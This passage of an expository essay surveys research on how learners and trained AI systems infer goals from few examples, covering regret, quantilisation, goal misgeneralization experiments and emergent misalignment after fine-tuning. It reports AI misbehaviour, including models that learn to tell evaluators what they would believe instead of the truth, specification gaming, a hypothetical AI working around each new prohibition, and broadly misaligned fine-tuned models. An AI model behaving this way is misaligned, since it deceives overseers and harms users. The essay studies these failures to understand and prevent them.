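Step 4 is a conjecture, which the paper supports with evidence about people. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to quantify each such bias. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When psychologists asked which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle over gambles, people gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

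The argument about the reversed pair needs no conjecture. That pair adds only two minus signs to the true pair, one for the planner and one for the reward, so the two are almost equally complex. Even if a preference for simplicity narrowed the choice to the true pair and its reverse, it would give the learner little reason to choose one over the other.

When a learner acts on the wrong reward, its *regret* is the difference between the best score it could have achieved and the score it gets. Suppose a reward R gives 1 for bringing a mug, −1 for a bowl and 0 for nothing, and −R is its reverse. The maximum regret under either is 2. A learner that brings a mug has a regret of 0 under R and 2 under −R. If it brings nothing, its regret is 1 under both. Whatever it does, the two regrets add up to 2, so at least one of them is half the maximum or more. The same calculation works for any reward function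 and its reverse. It gives the general bound that Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work, which is that for any policy, some reward makes the regret at least half of the worst possible.

Some language expresses the true pair in a single symbol, but designing that language would require knowing the true pair. The researchers therefore require only that a language can express a few basic operations briefly, such as changing a sign or finding the largest number on a list. They also consider some repairs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, and neither does penalising only the planner or only the reward, since each degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but it would admit mixtures, such as a person who acts by reflex in half of all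 situations and wants to do exactly what she does in the rest.

### Whether weakness or narrowness could help

The other rules for choosing a goal have the same problem. If the planner can be anything, the weakest goal is to accept every outcome, which is equivalent to a reward of zero. The learner concludes that the demonstrator doesn't care what it brings. Preferring the weakest goal also doesn't help the learner detect a reversal, because "mug" and "anything but a mug" both accept 8 of the 16 objects.

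If the learner places no restrictions on the demonstrator's planner, the narrowest goal it can infer accepts nothing, which would mean she failed every time. If the goal must accept whatever she did, the learner infers something like the third pair in the table, a reward for exactly her own actions. A learner that pursues this reward imitates her. It will forget to look inside the mug whenever she would, so it can't do better than she does, but it won't set out to bring her things she hates. Choosing the narrowest goal therefore fails less badly than the others, but only because of the added requirement that she wanted what she fetched, which is already an assumption about her planner.

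### Assumptions that would help

The usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is *noisy rationality*, which means that the person takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better actions are more likely. This assumption excludes the reversed reward and all three degenerate pairs, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that it predicts people better on some data than perfect rationality does. It handles repeated mistakes badly, because it treats them as independent accidents. Suppose the demonstrator prefers blue mugs, and the model gives her an 88% chance of choosing correctly each time. If habit makes her reach for a red one three times in a row, the model favours "she prefers red" by about 400 to 1.

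A much weaker assumption is enough to deal with the reversal alone. Replacing q with 1 − q and r with 1 − r doesn't change the maximum-entropy formula for D, so the formula gives a goal and its opposite the same weight. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues noticed this and broke the tie by assuming that the demonstrator does at least as well as random actions. That assumption is surely safe for most demonstrators, but it does little about biases, because someone can easily do better than random and still keep making the same mistake.

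Another approach is to learn the demonstrator's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe studies that infer a person's preferences together with specific faults, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to the near future. In these studies, someone has to list the possible faults in advance. A more flexible system, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, starts by assuming noisy rationality and adjusts its planner to fit a systematically irrational agent. It works because the planner starts close to a sensible one, so the learner never searches the whole space containing the degenerate pairs.

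The researchers think some such starting point is unavoidable. The same theorem applies to people, yet their judgements of one another's wishes and mistakes often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. The paper calls these *normative assumptions* because they include views about what counts as acting reasonably. The researchers see finding the smallest set that works as the way forward.

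One option is to look at how a person reaches her decision. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that he probably can't beat her. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this relies on a variable named "cards" really representing the cards, and nobody has such labels for the parts of a human brain.

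I would expect an ordinary person to watch Alice play a few more hands.

The researchers agree that this would settle the matter in practice, for example if she knew what Bob was holding. But they point out that anyone who reads her behaviour this way is already making many normative assumptions.

### The same problem in training by feedback

A similar problem arises when people train a system by judging its answers. Their judgments depend on both the facts and their ability to assess those facts, much as a demonstrator's behaviour depends on both a reward and a planner. Friedl and colleagues study this for *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of training a system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe.

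Suppose the demonstrator asks the learner whether each mug is clean and rewards the answers she thinks are right, but she can't see weedkiller. An honest learner gives its own best guess, whereas an *evaluation simulator* gives the answer she would believe. The paper proves a theorem for each of two situations.

- If she makes mistakes during training, and a learner can predict them, then every learner that earns the most reward it can is an evaluation simulator. Honest answers about contaminated mugs would have cost it reward.
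- If she makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, both learners do equally well in training. A method that is indifferent between learners that perform equally well may then produce either one.

The second theorem applies the paper's general lemma about goal misgeneralization, so it rules out only a guarantee of honesty. The first is more serious, because adding cases that the person giving feedback judges wrongly trains the learner to be less honest, so more feedback helps only as far as her judgement is good.

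In the paper's example, an engineer labels computer code as correct or faulty. Every label in training is right, but the engineer would miss subtle faults in code written to deceive. A system trained on these labels might learn to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would say, and these predictions differ only on the deceptive code.

The impossibility result applies to training methods that depend only on a system's behaviour. Developers can look inside an AI system more easily than inside Alice, and a method that used what they found could favour the honest learner. The developers would still have to know which internal state stands for "contaminated". Friedl and colleagues set that difficulty aside by assuming that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

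## When a goal that is too broad or too narrow does harm

One learner can be wrong more often than another and still do less harm. Suppose a learner infers the intended goal in nine houses out of ten, but in the tenth brings someone a mug with weedkiller on it. A second learner infers too narrow a goal in every house, and each time leaves one suitable mug on the shelf. If we score the harm from a contaminated mug as 100 and from a missing mug as 1, the first learner averages 10 per house and the second averages 1. The first would do less harm on average only if a contaminated mug scored below 10.

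### How sure the learner has to be

Suppose that, compared with bringing nothing, an object is worth b if the demonstrator accepts it and does harm h if she doesn't. If she accepts it with probability p, bringing it gains pb − (1 − p)h on average. This is positive when

p > h/(h + b).

Doctors face the same choice when they aren't sure whether a patient has a disease. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a sore throat, which a doctor may treat with antibiotics if a streptococcal infection is likely enough. The learner is unsure whether the demonstrator would accept the object, just as the doctor is unsure whether the patient has the infection.

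The blue mug had a 0.11 chance of being acceptable if she picked her examples at random from everything she wanted, and a 0.47 chance if they came up for reasons unrelated to what she wanted. With b = 1, the learner should act as follows.

| Harm of a wrong mug | Probability needed | If the chance is 0.11 | If the chance is 0.47 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | bring it | bring it |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | leave it | bring it |
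| 4 | 0.80 | leave it | leave it |

The sampling assumption changes the decision only when a wrong mug does between about one eighth and seven eighths as much harm as a right one does good. Outside that range, the learner doesn't need to know how she chose her examples, but it may still want to ask her about the mug. Suppose a wrong mug does 4 times as much harm as a right one does good, and the chance that this mug is right is 0.47. Asking first then gains 0.47 of a right mug's good on average, so it is better than leaving the mug on the shelf if the question itself does less harm than that.

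### When doing nothing is harmful

The formula accounts for the harm of inaction. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's original medical version, which compares four outcomes: treating or not treating a patient who has the disease, and treating or not treating one who doesn't. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* defines the benefit b as the difference that treatment makes to a patient who has the disease. The worse it is to leave such a patient untreated, the larger b is and the lower the threshold.

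Suppose the learner finds the demonstrator having an asthma attack, next to an inhaler that may or may not be hers. The right inhaler would prevent a harm of 20, and the wrong one would add a harm of 4. Handing it over is worthwhile if the probability that it is the right one exceeds 4/24, or about 0.17, so a probability of 0.47 is easily enough. But a learner that acts only when every fitting goal agrees would not hand it over. A learner that plans for the worst case would also wait, because the worst result of handing it over is −24 and the worst result of waiting is −20. It is more sensible to measure each option against the best one available in the same circumstances. Handing over the wrong inhaler is 4 worse than waiting, while withholding the right one is 20 worse than handing it over, so this method favors handing it over.

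Caution does much less harm when someone else is already doing the job. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an AI agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, people keep running the grid as before.

### What strong optimisation does to a broad goal

A learner that searches for the best outcome is more likely to choose one that its goal wrongly accepts than a learner that picks at random. Suppose a goal accepts 1,000 outcomes, one of which is harmful. A random choice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the harmful one. If the learner instead picks the outcome that scores highest, on speed or cost for example, and the harmful one has the top score, it picks that one every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point with a heap of apples that contains a single rotten one.

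Between these extremes, the risk grows as the search gets stronger. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser that multiplies each outcome's starting probability by eᵏˢ, where s is the outcome's score and k is the optimiser's power, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the harmful outcome scores 1 and the other 999 score 0, the harmful outcome's probability is 0.1% at k = 0, 13% at k = 5 and 96% at k = 10.

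The harmful outcome might score lowest, and then a maximiser would be safer than a random choice. Cross and colleagues prove only that the bad case is possible, but they assume very little to prove it. If people consider no outcome perfect, an agent can be catastrophic even if it misjudges only the worst outcome, by giving it a perfect score. In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction.

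| Trains that turn | Value to people | Value to the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| only train 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| only train 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| both, and they crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The more outcomes people consider perfect, the more errors it takes to guarantee a catastrophe. If the demonstrator is equally happy with any of the eight mugs in the house, the learner would have to misjudge nine objects, the eight mugs and one bowl, to score a bowl higher than every mug. But a single wrongly accepted bowl can still cause trouble if the learner breaks ties by distance and the bowl is nearest.

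Testing may not reveal the problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an error may look small on tested examples but be much larger for the behaviour that optimisation finds. An error with a known limit everywhere is less worrying, because if a score is never off by more than ε, the outcome that a maximiser picks is at most 2ε worse than the best one.

Marklund and colleagues argue that a few examples can't provide that assurance in a complex world. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. By comparison, three picks from sixteen objects and one refusal carry at most 13 bits of information. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, since an untrained robot would probably fall over. Limiting the agent's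 abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

*Quantilisation*, a method by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, is one way to set such a limit. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximiser that tries to make money on the stock market even if this crashes the market. A quantiliser instead ranks the actions that trusted demonstrators take by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. It therefore chooses any given action at most 1/q times as often as the demonstrators do. If they take a harmful action once in a thousand times, a quantiliser that picks from the top 10% takes it at most once in a hundred times, and one that picks from the top 1% takes it at most once in ten.

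*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisation on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game. Agents that maximised the stated reward scored well on it but did badly at the real task. For example, the hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and fell over. Quantilisers beat the maximisers on all three tasks. A quantiliser that copied the top 1% of demonstrations was much better at hopping than plain imitation, but quantilisers were somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee requires demonstrations of adequate quality and a limit on how far the score can underrate an action.

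A quantiliser has little to choose from when it has only a handful of demonstrations. If the demonstrator has fetched the same red mug three times, a quantiliser that picks from the top tenth of the demonstrator's actions will fetch that mug again.

### An ordinary goal by unusual means

Narrowing the goal doesn't help if the harm comes from how the learner achieves it. Suppose the demonstrator wants a red, empty mug from the kitchen, and the only red mug there is full of a guest's coffee. The learner pours the coffee down the sink and brings the demonstrator the mug. This satisfies all fifteen goals, including the narrowest, because they describe objects and not what happens to the coffee.

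A goal that covers whole histories, like the tasks of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, could exclude the pouring, and the narrowest such goal would, because the demonstrator has never done it. That goal would also stop the learner from opening a dishwasher it has never seen her open.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses a much more extreme case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments faster. Thorstad doubts that a system with a good understanding of human instructions would do this. When he put the plan to the language model GPT-4o, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is some evidence that a model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but weaker evidence about what a system would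 do if it came across the plan while searching for a fast cure.

### Permissions and prohibitions

When the demonstrator shows the learner things to avoid rather than things she wants, a narrow inference becomes the dangerous one. Suppose she points to the bleach, drain cleaner and antifreeze under the sink and tells the learner to keep them away from food. If the learner infers the narrowest prohibition that fits, it will apply the rule only to those three bottles and may put the weedkiller next to the bread.

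A narrow permission is also a broad prohibition, because it forbids the learner to bring anything else. In the house, the narrowest permission allows 1 object and forbids 15, while a prohibition that simply lists three objects forbids those and allows the other 13. The direction of each rule's errors therefore depends on whether the examples show what is permitted or what is forbidden.

| Rule | Usual error after examples of what she allows | Usual error after examples of what she forbids |
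| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | allows too much | forbids too much |
| Weakest | allows too much | forbids too much |
| Narrowest | forbids too much | allows too much |
| Keep every fitting goal and act only where all agree | forbids too much | forbids too much |

The first row depends on the language. If the language had a single word for those three bottles, the shortest prohibition would be narrow. The last row is the same in both columns because the learner tests its own actions rather than the size of a category. It takes an action only if every prohibition that fits the examples allows it. Without any examples of safe things, though, one of those prohibitions covers everything, so the learner can't act at all.

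The table also assumes that the learner treats forbidden things as examples of a category and generalises from them. The learner could instead count the outcomes that a prohibition leaves open, as in Bennett's counting step, which favours policies that allow more outcomes. The weakest policy would then forbid only the three bottles.

Computer security has a standard answer to this problem. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to list who may access a file rather than who may not. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to keep out someone who should have access, which people quickly notice, while a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to let in someone who shouldn't, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The claim that people quickly notice the first kind of mistake is less convincing for a learner that fetches things, since the demonstrator may not notice what the learner fails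 to bring.

A single default may also not suit every act. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) recommends treating sensitive acts, such as sharing a user's information, as forbidden unless permitted, and simple acts, such as walking, as permitted unless forbidden. This fits the threshold formula, since h is large for sensitive acts and small for simple ones.

People tend to treat a list of permissions or a list of prohibitions as complete. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, told 80 adults about a farm with two rules for mice. Some read that mice may visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and others read that mice must not visit them. They then rated how permissible it was to visit a green barn, from 1 to 6. The average was 1.93 after the two permissions and 5.74 after the two prohibitions, which replicated an earlier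 experiment by Nichols and Gaus in *Unspoken Rules*. People generalize this way because they assume that whoever teaches the rules knows them all and is being as informative as possible. Young children are more cautious. According to *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), children who learned prohibitions were restrictive about new cases until the age of 5.

A demonstrator who names three poisons may therefore lead the learner to treat everything else as safe, even if she has forgotten one.

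Strong optimisation makes an incomplete list of prohibitions more dangerous. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI that plans to maximise human happiness by giving people heroin. When its programmers forbid this, it switches to cocaine. When they forbid all known drugs, it starts researching a new one, and later it considers paying people to administer heroin. Each time, the best remaining plan is close to the one just forbidden. This wouldn't happen in noughts and crosses, where a programmer can check every square, but the real world has too many near substitutes. The article concludes that an AI should work within a list of approved strategies.

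In the comments, Christiano mostly agrees with the reasoning but doubts that it describes a likely mistake. He thinks a system that maximises something and patches the bad solutions one at a time looks so obviously unworkable that reasonable developers wouldn't build it.

### A duty to protect

A duty requires the learner to act, so a learner that infers too narrow a duty can fail to prevent harm. Suppose a demonstrator moves bleach and then dishwasher tablets out of a toddler's reach. The narrowest duty that fits covers only those two products, so the learner would leave weedkiller on the floor. If it inferred a broader duty, it would move the weedkiller and might also put the toddler's crayons on a high shelf, which would only be a nuisance.

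People seem to interpret duties narrowly. When Stegall and colleagues told 40 other adults that mice must visit the red and yellow barns, the adults gave a duty to visit the green barn an average rating of only 1.32 out of 6. People also tend to learn rules against causing harm rather than rules against letting it happen. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, describe an earlier finding that people inferred a rule against causing an outcome from a single example of someone intentionally causing it. They suggest that people expect rules to take this form because most rules they have learned do. If so, a learner that interprets the demonstrator the way people do may conclude that it must not give the toddler weedkiller but need not pick up the bottle.

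A broad duty can also do harm if the learner pursues it too hard. For example, a learner whose duty is to keep a toddler safe might never let the child leave a padded room, because by some measures the child is safest there.

### Concern for people nobody showed

The strongest argument for inferring broad goals concerns whom they protect. Suppose the demonstrator walks around people when she carries hot drinks, and so far they have all been members of her family. The narrowest rule that fits is not to scald her family, which gives the learner no reason to avoid the plumber. The broader rule, not to scald anyone, requires a few extra steps. If a scald is 1,000 times as bad as a detour, the learner should take the detour whenever there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the broader rule is right.

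A learner that uses the size principle may not reach even that threshold. If family members are a tenth of the people she could have avoided, and both rules start out equally likely, four examples reduce the probability of the broad rule to about 1 in 10,000.

People generalise more broadly than the size principle predicts. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, showed 480 adults and 120 children an imaginary island with two groups. A video marked four members of one group as breaking a rule by, for example, wearing ribbons. The participants then judged whether a member of the other group was breaking it too. When the first group made up 20% of the island, the size principle with equal priors predicted that 0.1% of answers would extend the rule to the other group, but 28% of adults' answers and 52% of children's did. A single learner following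 the size principle would reach 28% only if it started out thinking the broad rule about 240 times as likely as the narrow one.

The experiment suggests that a learner with equal priors would infer narrower rules than people expect it to. But its rules were about ribbons and hats, so it doesn't show that people extend moral concern just as readily.

One reply is that "don't scald anyone" is a prohibition, so its breadth makes the learner more cautious, as in the table. Broad concern is riskier as a goal to promote. A learner that tried to maximise everyone's comfort would have reasons to interfere with people who never asked for its help. It would also have more plans to choose from, and so more chances to choose a harmful one.

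Concern for living things can be too broad even if it only prohibits harming them. A learner that refused to harm any living thing couldn't wash a mug, because washing kills bacteria.

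## Which goals trained systems infer

A neural network in training doesn't explicitly apply any of these rules. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, and many goals may be consistent with that performance. To find out which one a network pursues, researchers test it in situations where those goals would lead to different actions.

### The coin and the wall

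In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent by trial, error and reward on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin always lay beside the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. It got the coin only slightly more often than an agent that just moves right with random jumps. They think the difference may come only from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

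More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. Out of 100,000 levels, that would be 2,000 informative ones, far more than a handful. But in a maze game where the agent had to find cheese in the top right-hand corner, it still headed for the corner when the researchers varied the cheese's position within a small area around it. The agent stopped relying on location only once that area was quite large.

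It can also be hard to say what goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun network had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials. So the actor had learned something like "move right", and the critic something like "reach the wall".

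A learned goal may also lie between two candidates. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid world where monsters chased it and shields destroyed the monsters. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Its behaviour fell between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". Training on games of 100 steps, which included some time without monsters, solved the problem.

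### Colour, shape and training history

Another of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments is similar to the house example. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Neither length nor weakness predicts this choice, because "yellow" and "line" are equally short and each fits two of the four combinations of colour and shape. The narrowest goal, "yellow line", fits neither object.

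*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied such choices on a much larger scale. Its agents learned to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and copies of them then trained on a second object, which made 108 agents in all. Further training in mazes that also held an object that earned no reward brought the total to 298 agents, from 190 training pipelines by the paper's count. The tests used 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that were new to the agents, and each agent played 100 games with each of the 276 possible pairs.

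The 108 agents had coherent preferences. The researchers used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the other pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Training did not require this consistency, since these agents had seen only one object at a time.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, contrary to the weakest-goal rule. With four colours and six shapes, "red" accepts 6 of the 24 objects and "cross" only 4, so under that rule an agent trained on red crosses should follow colour. Length favours neither goal, because each requires one value. The agents responded to *salience*, meaning how readily a feature affects what the network learns.

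In Brown and Young's model of this process, an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed target, and each of its features receives a share of the increase proportional to its salience. Suppose shape is three times as salient as colour, the target is 1 and all values start at 0. In the house, a learner that trains on red mugs and then on blue mugs would end up with the following values.

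| Object | Value after red mugs | Value after blue mugs as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| red mug | 1 | 1.19 |
| blue mug | 0.75 | 1 |
| red bowl | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| blue bowl | 0 | 0.06 |

In the second stage, "mug" already supplies 0.75 of the target, so "blue" gains only a quarter of the missing 0.25, while "red" keeps its value. The learner would still choose a red mug over a blue one, even though its most recent training was on blue mugs. The real agents behaved similarly. Features they had learned to value early kept their value, and when both goals shared a feature, the agents valued the new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

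In the full model, training on one feature can also change the value of another. The model has 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, and when fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to matter less than which objects the agents trained on.

One could call this a preference for short goals in a language that has shorter words for shapes than for colours, but discovering that language requires training networks, and it may not carry over to other networks. The agent trained on yellow lines followed colour, whereas Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape. Brown and Young used one network design and trained each agent only once, so their salience values may be a poor guide to other systems.

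### Training against the worst case

Langosco and colleagues needed some levels that distinguished the coin from the wall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what happens when such *distinguishing* levels are rare. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing, and training finds some policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible. Their first theorem is about ordinary training, which maximises the average score.

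1. On levels that aren't distinguishing, a policy that pursues the wrong goal optimally also gets the best score under the true goal.
2. On distinguishing levels, it loses at most 1.
3. Its average loss is therefore at most α.
4. If α is no greater than ε, this policy is within ε of the best, so training may produce it.

For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing and training gets within 2% of the best score, the agent may learn the wrong goal. Like the lemma by Friedl and colleagues, the theorem shows only that this is possible.

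The second theorem is about training for *minimax regret*. Regret is how far the agent's score falls short of the best possible score. An adversary picks the levels where regret is greatest, and training tries to make that worst-case regret as small as possible. An agent that can see which level it is in could play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of zero, the agent's regret is at most ε on every level, and therefore on average, however often distinguishing levels come up after training.

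The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose, and the reward on those levels has to be correct. The second condition may be harder to meet, because a designer is most likely to overlook rare cases. In the house example, the adversary could discover that whether the learner brings a blue mug matters, but the demonstrator would still have to say whether she wanted one. If the agent can't see everything about the level, the bound also has to allow for the regret that no single policy could avoid.

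The researchers tested both kinds of training in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

| True goal | Wrong goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| reach the cheese | go to the corner where the cheese usually is | about 10% |
| reach the cheese | go to the dish that the cheese is usually on | about 1% |
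| open chests | collect more keys than the chests need | about 10% |

The regret-based methods store levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high, and train on those more often. In the corner task, all these methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. The most advanced version also edited the stored levels to make similar ones, and calculated the best possible score exactly. It was robust in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. With no distinguishing levels, it could still succeed if its edits could create some.

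Designers usually can't calculate the best possible score, so they estimate it from the best score the agent has achieved. With that estimate, the version that edits levels did worse than ordinary training on the keys-and-chests task. Chests are rare in that task's distinguishing levels, and an agent seldom scores well there by chance, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could do.

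### Rules from a few examples

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in their instructions, with no further training. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of working out sums such as "j + o − 6". In each example, the computer asked the user for the two unknown values and then gave the answer. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when a sum had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, its first reply was "What's 6?" and only then did it answer, although its instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known.

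Every example happened to contain at least one question, and Gopher treated this as part of the goal. Find-S would do the same if the description of each example recorded whether the computer asked anything. Gopher didn't infer the narrowest goal, which would have been to ask exactly two questions.

More recent models can solve harder puzzles from a few examples, but not always by the rule the designer intended. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models the 480 puzzles in the ConceptARC test. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. The researchers also asked for the rule in words. OpenAI's o3 got 77% right when it received the grids as text, compared with 73% for people who saw them as pictures.

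In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. The numbers were arbitrary codes for writing the colours as text, and people solving the puzzle never saw them. The model therefore had terms available that the designer wouldn't have thought of using.

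In another puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer from an unintended rule, so counting right answers can overstate how often a model infers the intended one. The best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. This comparison may somewhat overstate people's advantage, because the researchers had people's rules only for puzzles those people had solved.

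When the models saw pictures, by contrast, o3 solved only 29% of the puzzles even with programming tools, but many of the models' rules captured the intended idea. A learner can therefore infer the right goal and still fail to carry it out.

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested directly whether models prefer simple explanations. They described invented worlds with some facts missing and asked models for hypotheses to explain a set of observations. An example with real animals shows how they score the answers. Three hypotheses are enough to explain the observations, and one of them is that all rodents are mammals. A model might replace that one with two narrower hypotheses, that all rats are mammals and that all squirrels are mammals, and add that all cats are hairy, which already follows from the others. These five hypotheses also explain all the observations,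 but they explain less on average, so the answer scores 0.67 instead of 1.

Seven models, including GPT-5.4, found the simplest hypothesis more than 80% of the time when the world was simple and only one fact was missing. In more complex worlds, they often gave hypotheses that explained all the observations but were not the simplest. Worked examples and training on problems with checkable answers helped only moderately. A model with a bias toward short explanations may still fail to find them, so these results don't establish whether the models have that bias.

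### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, usually on a small, specialised dataset. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models began to behave badly in ways unrelated to code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, mention a survey in which experts found this result highly unexpected.

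Fine-tuning on wrong answers in fields other than code can also make a model broadly misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in each of several fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every dataset had this effect, which was slightly larger for subtly wrong answers than for obviously wrong ones.

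A model trained on bad medical advice could learn either "give bad medical advice" or something broader. *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy* (Soligo, Turner et al., 2025) investigates why it learns the broader goal. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice from other fields didn't produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. When a sixth of the examples were bad, the model still became broadly misaligned, and with a smaller share of bad examples it hardly learned to give bad medical advice.

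Penalising any change in the model's answers outside medicine did produce a narrow model. It gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The two kinds of model could then be compared in three ways.

- *Efficiency*: they scaled each model's changes up and down and measured how well it predicted the bad medical advice. The broad model predicted it better, with a smaller total change to the network.
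- *Stability*: they added random noise to the changes. The narrow model's predictions got worse faster.
- *Reversion*: they removed the penalty and continued training. The narrow model became broadly misaligned.

The first result is surprising because all the training examples were medical, which is exactly what the narrow model had specialised in. One possible reason, suggested in the discussion under the post, is that a narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not, and its classification will sometimes be uncertain, as with a question about jaw pain. If it gives the bad answer a probability of 95%, its loss is only 0.07 bits. But if it mistakes a medical question for something else and gives the bad answer a probability of 1%, its loss is 6.6 bits, about 90 times as much. A model that always gives bad advice avoids both losses. The researchers had not yet tested this hypothesis.

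This is probably the best evidence here that networks tend to learn short goals, provided length means the size of the change to the network. "Medical" is an extra clause that no training example requires, and the network learns the goal without it. The broad goal is also the weaker of the two, so the experiment can't show whether length or weakness explains the result. The result does count against choosing the narrowest goal and against the size principle, since both would keep the clause. But the researchers don't know why bad medical advice and praise for Hitler, which seem quite different to people, should belong to one compact concept.

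*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a related attempt to avoid the broad result by varying the learning rate during fine-tuning. None of the 29 schedules tested improved broad behaviour without fitting the training data less well.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues also trained models on only a handful of examples, repeated many times, and some of these models came out narrow. In the smallest setup where they did this, about four different examples gave a narrow model, while five sometimes gave a broad one. A larger setup still gave narrow models with somewhere between 15 and 25 examples. These narrow models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin, so perhaps they had partly memorised the examples. Even so, the size principle predicts the opposite trend, that goals get narrower as examples accumulate.

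### What the examples suggest about their author

A model can learn different things from the same answers, depending on the apparent reason for them. Betley and colleagues found that training on the insecure code no longer caused broad misalignment when the user gave a harmless reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. The flawed code was then little evidence of the character of whoever wrote it. Similarly, a demonstrator who fetches three red mugs because someone asked for red ones gives no evidence that she likes red.

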